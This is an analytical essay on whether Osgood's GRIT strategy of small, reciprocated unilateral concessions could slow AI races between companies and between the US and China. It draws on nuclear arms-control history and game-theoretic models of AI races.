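# Whether Fast AI Races Leave Room for Safe Unilateral Concessions

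## What GRIT proposes and why AI races seem to rule it out

Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for reversing an arms race without first negotiating an agreement. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side announces a small concession, carries it out, and invites its rival to respond with a concession of some kind. If the rival does, the next step can be larger. President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and the American and Soviet nuclear cuts of 1991 roughly followed this pattern.

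Companies and governments that develop advanced AI face a version of the problem Osgood addressed. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies appealed for a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses their appeal. Yet each developer fears that slowing down alone would give a less cautious rival the advantage. A unilateral concession is a step that limits or exposes one side before the rival has agreed to anything in return. Whether AI developers can safely take such steps depends on how much they would lose and whether they could recover it.

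### The spiral of fear

Osgood thought that ordinary habits of mind largely drove arms races. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) describes a tendency he called psycho-logic, in which people who see their own side as good assume that the opponent must be bad. They then find it acceptable for their own government to send troops to a friendly country on the opponent's border, but outrageous for the opponent to do the same. Anxiety makes this worse, because people under stress fall back on their strongest habits and consider fewer alternatives. Each side sees the other's precautions as threats and responds with its own precautions, which the other side also sees as threats.

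Osgood also noticed that deliberate escalation needs no agreement to keep it going. One government acts unilaterally, its opponent feels pressure to respond, and the actions gradually grow. He proposed using the same mechanism to lower tension step by step. The 1962 book called the result "an arms race in reverse" and described the process as "more like courtship than marriage" (as quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987). The two sides watch and respond to each other's moves without having promised anything.

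GRIT is meant to reduce mistrust, so it should help only when mistrust keeps rivals from cooperating. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had many conflicting interests in 1963 but shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war, and that mistrust kept them from acting on it. If two rivals understand each other perfectly well and both want a prize only one can have, reassurance does not remove their reason to compete.

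### Osgood's rules

Osgood's 1983 version has ten rules. Six of them concern how to make a rival believe a concession and want to answer it:

- Announce each step a reasonable time in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
- Carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
- Make it as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible.
- Invite an answer without specifying exactly what it should be. A precise demand carries an implied threat, and Osgood believed that a rival's own voluntary act would do the most to soften the rival's attitude.
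- Do not mix conciliation with threats, since each destroys the credibility of the other.
- Keep going for a considerable time even if no answer comes. Osgood compared this to steadily pounding a nail.

Osgood also warned against opening with a large and sudden step, because the rival might take it as a sign of weakness and become more aggressive. GRIT therefore differs from a complete halt to AI development, which is the subject of much of the debate about AI.

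The other four rules protect the side that goes first. It should spread its concessions across different fields and regions so that no single position becomes weak. It can take a riskier step after an adequate response, but should keep taking steps of about the same risk if the other side doesn't respond. It should keep enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack. Above all, it must never give up its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after a nuclear attack.

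The retaliation rule limits what a state can concede. As the title of his 1962 book implies, Osgood offered an alternative to surrender as well as to war, and he wanted each step to fall "well within" the security limits of the side taking it. A state could therefore give up only the nuclear weapons it didn't need for retaliation. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood's 1980 statement of the criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover in case the rival defects.

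In Bunn's summary of the strategy, each step has to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. GRIT can start only if at least one available step meets both conditions. Bidgood cites the scholar Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaved well over small matters will do so when higher stakes increase the temptation to cheat.

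The rule on conventional forces matters more for AI than its place in the list suggests. A country can retaliate with nuclear weapons if enough of them would survive an attack, and a rival's larger stockpile does not by itself change that. Conventional strength is relative, and Osgood asked for rough parity wherever the two sides confronted each other. They could reduce their forces together, starting in the regions of least tension, but neither could cut far alone. GRIT therefore had a provision for contests in which relative strength matters, and it left much less room for unilateral cuts.

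### Two races and what it means to lead them

Ferguson (2026), a historian writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two "barely controlled" AI races. One is between roughly five companies, though Ferguson allows that there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen. The other is between the United States and China. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also describes "dual AI races".

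The race between companies and the race between countries overlap, but a concession can cause different losses in each. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to a competitor in the same city while China gains nothing. If a government slows all its companies equally, their ranking at home stays the same, but the country may still fall behind other countries.

In arguments about both races, the *frontier* is the most capable AI systems in existence, or the companies that build them. A *lead* usually means the *raw lead*, which is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. If a follower's best system today matches what the leader had nine months ago, the raw lead is nine months. But if the leader stopped, the follower might catch up in less than nine months.

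A race is *winner-take-all* if nearly all of the prize goes to whoever finishes first. A state has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is superior enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. This is a stronger condition, because one company could capture nearly the whole market for AI without giving its home country such an advantage.

The second idea drives much of the rivalry between governments. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to states' expectation that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI here means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. President Trump has expressed the same idea: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

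Whether China shares this view is uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence is suggestive at best, since they can judge only what China says and does in public. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold. That would closely resemble the spiral Osgood described, and a reassuring step should do the most good in that situation.

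### The argument that no concession is safe

The objection to going first was common in 2026. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American AI companies and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. Fortune (2026) cited experts who said that a company that slowed down alone would likewise risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. In September, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

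Put as an argument against GRIT, the objection has four premises:

1. **A concession must leave its maker secure.** Osgood's own rules require this. See *Why nuclear overkill made unilateral cuts cheap*.
2. **Security in an AI race depends on relative position.** No fixed level of AI capability protects its owner regardless of what the rival has. See *What restraint costs when the winner takes most of the prize*.
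3. **Restraint loses position.** The rival keeps moving while the other side holds back. See *How long a leader can pause before a rival catches up*, *When one company slows down and its competitors do not* and *Concessions that give up little capability*.
4. **Lost position may be impossible to recover.** The rival may reach a decisive strategic advantage first. See *Whether arriving first would be decisive*.

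So no meaningful concession is safe.

The word "meaningful" is there because some steps are plainly safe. A company could safely publish a statement of good intentions, but its rivals could ignore it. The section *Whether a rival would believe a cheap concession and answer it* discusses that problem.

The premises are plausible, but they don't establish the conclusion on their own, because losing position is a matter of degree. A leader who is nine months ahead and gives up two weeks is still ahead, and GRIT requires only small losses like this at the start. To rule them out, a critic must also argue either that no lead is large enough for a leader to give any of it up safely, or that nobody can tell how much a leader can safely give up. The second claim is easier to defend. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that estimates of AI capabilities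 are imprecise and often wrong. A cautious government that can't measure its margin might act as if it had none. A follower's problem is simpler because it has no lead to give up.

Under the fourth premise, two attractive features of GRIT, reversibility and persistence, become liabilities. In Bunn's account, a state whose rival fails to respond can reverse its concessions without losing much. A developer that ends a pause regains its former speed, but the rival keeps any advantage it gained during the pause. Persistence increases the loss, because ten unanswered one-week pauses put the developer ten weeks behind where it would have been. Osgood's advice to spread concessions across different fields would help only if some of those fields did not affect the pace of development.

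However, the argument overlooks the dangers of continuing to race by comparing a concession with perfect safety. Osgood argued that doing nothing in the Cold War was risky too, and that the risks of GRIT at least came in small amounts. For AI, Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing: a country might lose the race, the race might provoke a war, or people might lose control of the systems they build. A country could therefore give up some of its lead and still end up safer. How much safer depends on the rival, because a unilateral pause reduces the danger only from the pausing side's own systems.

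### Neighbouring proposals

Several writers have recommended GRIT by name for other conflicts: Bunn (2013) for the standoff over Iran's nuclear programme, Bidgood for nuclear talks between the United States and Russia, and Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* for the war in Ukraine. No published proposal appears to apply it by name to AI races. Its application to them is mostly an inference from similar proposals, which tend to share only one or two of its features.

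Rendall and colleagues come fairly close to GRIT. They suggest that a country do AI safety research on its own and share the results, partly to signal that it wants to cooperate. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their proposal is unilateral and invites trust, but it doesn't include a series of increasingly large steps.

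*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might commit itself, without waiting for an agreement, not to trample other countries once it has powerful AI. This commitment would limit how the United States uses a lead in AI, but it could still race to gain one. CNAS (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends confidence-building measures for military AI, some of them unilateral. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, suggests that countries unwilling to sign a treaty begin with voluntary national or bilateral steps.

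Other proposals also move in gradual steps but don't begin with a unilateral concession. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* presents a phased slowdown as a reciprocal arms-control measure because a company that slows alone risks losing. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes that nations jointly set progressively stronger milestones.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to bring about a mutual deal. This is nearly the opposite of Osgood's approach, which rules out mixing threats with conciliation. Salib's claim about China is also awkward for GRIT, because a leader that concedes only as much as it can without losing its lead is asking the follower to reciprocate while remaining behind.

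The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "What unilateral mechanisms could reduce racing?" among its open questions, along with what a developer would give up by making different soft commitments.

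## Why nuclear overkill made unilateral cuts cheap

By the 1960s the United States had far more nuclear weapons than it needed to deter an attack. *Overkill* is the part of an arsenal beyond what a state needs to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. A state could give up some of its overkill and stay almost as secure, so it could easily meet Osgood's demand that first steps be safe.

### How much retaliation is enough

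In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that the United States had more than 2,200 weapons in its alert forces alone, and that 400 of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

Each additional warhead added less damage than the last. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises calculations that two of McNamara's analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later published. If the United States retaliated with 100 one-megaton warheads, it would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number of warheads to 200 would raise those shares only to 21% and 72%.

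The returns on additional warheads fell because the targets, cities and heavy industry, couldn't move. Leitenberg (2026) explains that planners could therefore treat the target list as more or less constant and match warheads to it. The size of the rival's arsenal mattered only if the rival could destroy the retaliating weapons first or shoot them down on the way. Another Soviet missile aimed at Chicago, for example, did not increase the number of American warheads needed to destroy Moscow.

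Nobody knew exactly how much damage would deter Soviet leaders. The official standard was destroying 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry, which Enthoven and Smith described as a judgment by the Secretary of Defense that the President and Congress accepted. But the surplus was so large that the arsenal would still have been big enough even if that judgment were quite wrong.

### A worked example

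Suppose a state has 2,200 warheads and needs 400 to reach their targets, as in McNamara's speech. Suppose also, for illustration, that half would survive a first strike and 80% of those would get through.

Warheads delivered = 2,200 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 880

The state needs 400 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 1,000 warheads to deliver 400. It could therefore scrap 1,200 warheads, or 55% of its arsenal, and still deter an attack even if its rival scrapped nothing. A cautious first cut of 5% would reduce the number delivered from 880 to 836.

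The room for cuts depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Warheads delivered | Smallest sufficient arsenal | Room to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 880 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| The state needs to deliver 800 | 880 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Missile defence stops half of the warheads that would have got through | 440 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Only 10% survive the first strike | 176 | 5,000 | None |
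| The state starts with 300 warheads | 120 | 1,000 | None |

The arithmetic assumes that the same share of weapons survives an attack whatever the size of the arsenal. But an attacker that kept all its own warheads could aim more of them at each remaining target. A careful state would therefore scrap its most vulnerable weapons first and keep the ones that are hard to find. In 1967 the United States had 656 missile launchers on submarines, most of them hidden at sea.

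### When the margin was thin

American planners took the lower rows of the table seriously. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* about the 1968 budget described the worst case worth preparing for as Soviet missiles that each carried several accurate warheads, combined with an extensive missile defence. One set of estimates shows how accurate attacks could raise the ten-year cost of each thousand pounds of missile payload that survived. For land-based Minuteman II missiles, the cost was $6.9 million after a light Soviet attack and $62 million after a heavy one, because so little would survive. For Polaris submarines, it was $31.8 million in both cases.

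McNamara concluded that American retaliation would be adequate even then. The Soviet Union had less to spare. Under a deliberately pessimistic estimate, if it spent its money on accurate multiple warheads and missile defence, its missiles would kill fewer than 10% of Americans after an American first strike. China had no missile that could reach the United States from Chinese territory, and McNamara expected the US Navy to be able to sink China's one missile submarine during the six-week voyage.

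Overkill therefore varied by country, and the United States had the most. China could not have cut anything safely, because it didn't yet have a secure way to retaliate against the United States.

### Kennedy's test halt, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and, according to the Harvard website Russia Matters, completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in a month and a half. In the following months, each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and modest troop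 withdrawals in Central Europe.

Kennedy's step restricted the development of new weapons but removed no existing ones, so it is closer to a pause in AI development than a cut in warheads would be. According to Time's *Defense*, McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would prevent the United States from developing a 100-megaton bomb. The country could still build a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without testing, and a 35-megaton missile warhead with the underground tests that the treaty allowed. McNamara saw no need for the larger bomb, since dividing an attack among smaller bombs would cause more destruction. He thought the most serious risk was "euphoria", which might make Americans neglect their defences.

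In *The Kennedy Experiment*, as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that the critics' fears about the episode had not come true. The Soviet Union responded, but it then added initiatives of its own, which the United States had to match or spoil the new mood. By autumn the process was stalling. The administration thought public hopes had risen too high, West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching.

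Kennedy was probably not deliberately applying GRIT. Bunn writes for the Belfer Center that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he heard of GRIT only much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The 1963 steps are still good evidence that a rival may quickly reciprocate a concession that sacrifices little, but weaker evidence that such exchanges will lead to disarmament, because both countries kept testing underground.

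### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times when it did not. The Reagan administration said that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and that it could not adequately verify a ban. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

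This is the most useful of the three cases for judging what a country loses when its concession goes unanswered. Gorbachev roughly followed Osgood's advice. He announced a halt, carried it out and kept to it for a year and a half, but got no matching halt in return. The Soviet Union lost time in weapons development, but its existing missiles worked as well as before, so its ability to retaliate hardly changed.

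Americans had a similar complaint about the Soviet Union. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build they build; when we cut they build" (quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, 2025).

The testing race did end a few years later, when Moscow declared another moratorium in 1991 and the United States stopped testing in 1992 (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). By then the Cold War was over, so it is hard to say how much the Soviet example contributed.

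### The cuts of autumn 1991

The largest unilateral cuts came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons such as artillery shells) and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Gorbachev largely matched these steps on 5 October. He also proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not prepared to begin them. Russian President Boris Yeltsin renewed the Soviet pledges in early 1992.

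The National Institute for Public Policy reports that the United States planned to cut its tactical warheads from 8,000 to 1,600 and its strategic, or long-range, warheads from 13,000 to 9,500. The strategic cut was partly due to a treaty signed that July. Many of the remaining strategic warheads might not have survived an attack, but they numbered more than twenty times the 400 that McNamara had wanted to deliver. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, told reporters, "Under this plan, we believe we will have enough."

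Reassurance was only one of the motives. Bush's advisers feared that terrorists or rogue military units might obtain Soviet tactical weapons. Soviet leaders shared this fear, and Sokov and Potter mention that a group in Azerbaijan tried to seize some of the weapons. Bush was also willing to make the American cuts whatever Moscow did. Because the two sides wanted many of the same things before either moved, the quick Soviet reply in 1991 is weaker evidence than it might seem that GRIT can change a rival's attitude.

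Critics say Russia did not keep its side of the bargain. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Arms Control, Extended Deterrence and Assurance* (2024) concludes that the reciprocity the United States hoped for "ultimately did not take place". The institute's milder 2025 version of the study says the Soviet Union took reciprocal action on most of Bush's initiatives.

The record is hard to settle because the pledges included no starting figures or inspections. The two sides even disagreed about what "central storage" of warheads meant. The United States took it to mean sites far from the bases that housed the missiles and aircraft, while Russia counted any site under the Defence Ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. In 2004 Russia said it had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75%, and six months later it said it no longer considered itself bound.

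Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely finished the promised cuts anyway, about four years after the United States. They credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons in total, more than any treaty had. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the US State Department later found Russia in compliance. The evidence points to a large but unverified Russian response. Even if Russia cheated, the United States still had thousands of strategic weapons to retaliate with.

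### Whether superiority matters

Some strategists think warheads beyond the number needed to retaliate are still useful. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with the larger arsenal can destroy more of its enemy's weapons and would therefore suffer less in a nuclear war. In his view, this lets it run greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent is more likely to back down. If Kroenig is right, a state that gives up its extra warheads can still deter an attack but loses bargaining power.

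*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, a Stimson Center report by Preble and Ruiz (2026), rejects this. They argue that superiority is of little use for *compellence*, or forcing an opponent to do something, because few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over less than survival. They cite a 2017 study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that states with a nuclear monopoly succeeded in 16% of their attempts at coercion, compared with 33% for states without nuclear weapons. This comparison makes a large coercive advantage less likely, but it does not prove that the weapons are useless, because states that have them may attempt harder things.

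Preble and Ruiz also accuse Kroenig of contradicting himself, since he values attacks on enemy weapons but measures the results in civilian deaths. This criticism is less convincing, because destroying a missile before launch saves the people it would have killed.

Preble and Ruiz disagree with the National Institute for Public Policy less than it seems, because the two focus on different kinds of deterrence. Preble and Ruiz discuss only how a state deters a nuclear attack on its own territory. The Institute focuses mainly on *extended deterrence*, the promise to use nuclear weapons to defend allies. Its analyst Matthew Costlow argues that the 1991 cuts left the United States with few options between conventional war and a strategic nuclear strike, so allies may doubt that it would respond if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. Both claims can be true, because the cuts did little to endanger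 the United States itself but may have increased the risk to its allies.

### Four safeguards and their AI counterparts

The fixed list of targets gave each nuclear state a threshold beyond which more weapons added little. Where AI developers compete directly, there is no obvious equivalent. A company wants a better model than its competitors have, and an AI that is good enough to defend a network today may fail against a stronger attacker next year. AI is closer here to the conventional forces in Osgood's plan. Countries that already have a secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons keep their threshold during an AI race, unless advanced AI undermines that ability. *Whether arriving first would be decisive* considers this possibility.

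Nuclear arsenals changed slowly. McNamara expected to detect new Soviet multiple-warhead missiles about three years before the Soviet Union deployed them in large numbers, and the United States took until 2003 to complete the cuts it announced in 1991. A state that had conceded too much would usually have had years to notice and respond. AI developers measure their leads in months, so they would have to detect a mistake much sooner.

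McNamara's memorandum put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1966 at between 310 and 364. Tactical warheads were much harder to count. American officials put the Soviet total in 1991 at 17,000, while an unofficial estimate cited by Sokov and Potter was almost 22,000. Bush could go ahead with cuts despite this uncertainty because the United States knew how many warheads it needed for its own retaliation. Outsiders can count some of the chips and data centres used for AI, but they can't see how well a rival uses them. This uncertainty is more dangerous in AI because there is no level of capability that is enough whatever the rival has, so a leader has to know the rival's strength to work out how much it can safely give up.

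A state could restart nuclear tests fairly quickly, as the Soviet Union did in 1987, but rebuilding weapons was harder. The Pentagon kept some sea-launched warheads in storage after 1991 as insurance, but the factories and workforce shrank. The National Institute for Public Policy quotes an Energy Department official who warned in 1992 that it would probably take a couple of years to return to heavy production. Some AI concessions are easier to undo. A company that withholds a finished model can release it later. But an AI developer that pauses can't get back the lost research time, whereas a nuclear state that rebuilt its discarded warheads would again have enough to retaliate.

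## What restraint costs when the winner takes most of the prize

An AI developer that slows down gives up part of its chance of coming first. Several game-theoretic models estimate how much it loses by doing so. Most of their inputs are guesses, so the models are more useful for identifying which assumptions make the loss large than for their exact figures.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

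*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s minus the lead. It has two options:

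- **Overtake:** it receives about s − lead.
- **Let the leader win:** it receives (1 − enmity) × s.

The follower stays behind as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first. Rearranging gives the highest safety level the leader can afford:

Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

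In the first case, if the leader concedes too much by raising its safety from 0.6 to 0.8 and keeping it there, the follower can win with safety just under 0.5. Winning is then worth more to the follower than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win, so it overtakes. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50% because the less careful team now builds the AI. In this model the leader already uses its whole lead for safety, so it has none left for a further concession that slows it down.

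However, the follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be. If the follower minded losing less, the leader could be safer without a larger lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a pledge by every competitor to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose they pledge half, and regard the donations as 20% as bad as a disaster. In the case with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader can be fully safe.

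The clause takes effect only when everyone has signed. A promise by the leader alone would achieve less, because a follower that overtook the leader would keep its whole prize. But if the follower believed the promise, the leader could still raise its safety from 0.6 to about 0.86. With this kind of unilateral concession, the leader gives up part of the prize but no speed.

The model has two important weaknesses. It assumes that the smallest lead guarantees victory, which overstates how predictable research is. It also caps enmity at 1, so a disaster can never be worse than losing to the most hated rival. The model therefore can't represent the belief that human extinction would be far worse than a Chinese or American victory, even though that belief would be a strong reason for restraint.

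### What rivals learn about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may take more risks when they know more. They compared three situations, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that capability counts for a lot compared with cutting corners on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
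|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A small cut in safety changes the winner only if the race is very close. A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities has little reason to cut safety, because a very close race is unlikely. Once two teams learn that they are almost level, each has a strong reason to cut it. Adding competitors makes this worse because the gap between the top two tends to shrink. With full information, enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

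This result complicates the use of GRIT, which depends on concessions that the rival can see. A developer that lets its rival verify a concession may also reveal how far ahead it is.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that the danger of information depends on how much luck there is in the race. They replaced the rule that the highest score always wins with a *contest function*, which converts the competitors' relative performance into each one's chance of winning. Its *decisiveness* input sets how much a small lead raises the leader's chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, that chance is 52% if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and more than 99% if it is 50.

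In their model, making capabilities public leads states that are far apart to compete less, but leads states that are close to cut safety drastically. The reduction in competition is the larger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They cite the Manhattan Project as an example of the harm that not knowing can cause. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

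A large visible gap doesn't always calm a race. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of how a lagging state decides whether to use a risky technology, a moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A leader that reveals the size of its lead to a bitter rival may therefore provoke that rival into using the risky technology.

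### Pausing alone in an even race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) applies a similar contest function to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state accepts no risk from its own AI but is less likely to win. Because it can still win, "pausing" here resembles very careful development more than a complete stop.

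If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead ÷ σ))

where σ is technological uncertainty and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Pausing while the rival races reduces a state's effective lead by 0.15. If the states are level and σ is 0.1, the lone pauser's chance of winning falls from 50% to

1 ÷ (1 + e^1.5) = 18%

A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, so a winner-take-all race has W = 1. In a catastrophe both states receive −C.

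A state that pauses alone gains little safety. When both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. When one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time and still runs a 15% risk, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls to 12.3%. The pausing state gives up 32 percentage points of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by 2.7 points.

Its expected payoffs are:

- **Race:** 0.85 − 0.425W − 0.15C
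- **Pause alone:** 0.877 − 0.695W − 0.123C

Pausing alone is better if W is no more than (1 + C) ÷ 9.86. If the rival would pause too, the limit on W rises to (1 + C) ÷ 2.59, which is much easier to meet. The condition for pausing alone is also easier to meet for a front-runner with a lead of 0.2. Its chance of winning falls from 88% to 62% if it pauses alone, and pausing is better if W is no more than (1 + C) ÷ 2.35.

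| Harm from a catastrophe (C) | Largest W for a lone pause, even race | Largest W for pausing if the rival pauses, even race | Largest W for a lone pause with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 1, as bad as a safe win is good | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, pausing alone in an even race is worthwhile only if the winner's advantage is at most about a fifth of the prize. If the winner takes the whole prize, pausing alone is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good (C ≥ 8.9).

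In a winner-take-all race between equals, each state would pause if the other did but race if the other raced across a wide range of C, from 1.6 to 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". GRIT was designed for it, since both states want to stop but neither is willing to stop alone. Below 1.6, both race whatever the other does, so reassurance would not change their behavior.

A clear lead creates a different problem because the two sides have reason to pause at different values of C. With a lead of 0.2 and W = 1, the front-runner should pause alone once C reaches 1.4, but the laggard should reciprocate only once C reaches 3.6. Between these values, the front-runner's pause is rational even though its rival exploits it. GRIT would protect the front-runner from a serious mistake in this range but would not start a sequence of concessions.

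Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests that decision-makers' estimates of C are rising. But the case for a lone pause depends on whether they put C at 1 or 10, which the evidence doesn't establish.

The biggest limitation for judging GRIT is that each state chooses only once, between racing and a full pause, so it can't take a small step, watch the rival and reconsider. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, more safety without a halt, would be rational in a narrow range of conditions.

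### Short races and long ones

A rival's good behaviour is worth more if there is still time to reward it. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this by modelling a race with many rounds. Developers earn a small income in each round and a large prize for finishing first. Safe developers pay a cost and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their earnings. Over time, developers imitate whoever is doing best.

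Some developers, called *conditional*, start safely and then copy what their competitor did in the previous round. This is the simplest form of reciprocity, but they give up on an unresponsive rival much sooner than Osgood recommended.

When the race is short, the prize is so large compared with the income from each round that only the prize matters. Let p be the risk of disaster and suppose that unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Relative to the prize divided by the number of rounds, the average payoffs are:

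| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

Safe play tends to spread if its two payoffs add up to more than the two unsafe payoffs. This requires 0.5 > 2.25 × (1 − p), where p is the risk, so the risk must be above 78%. But two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever the risk is above 33%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with safe development, but competition pushes them towards unsafe development.

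In a short race, a conditional developer, which starts safely and switches after one round, does no better than an unconditionally safe one. It is already behind when it switches, and an unsafe rival takes the whole prize.

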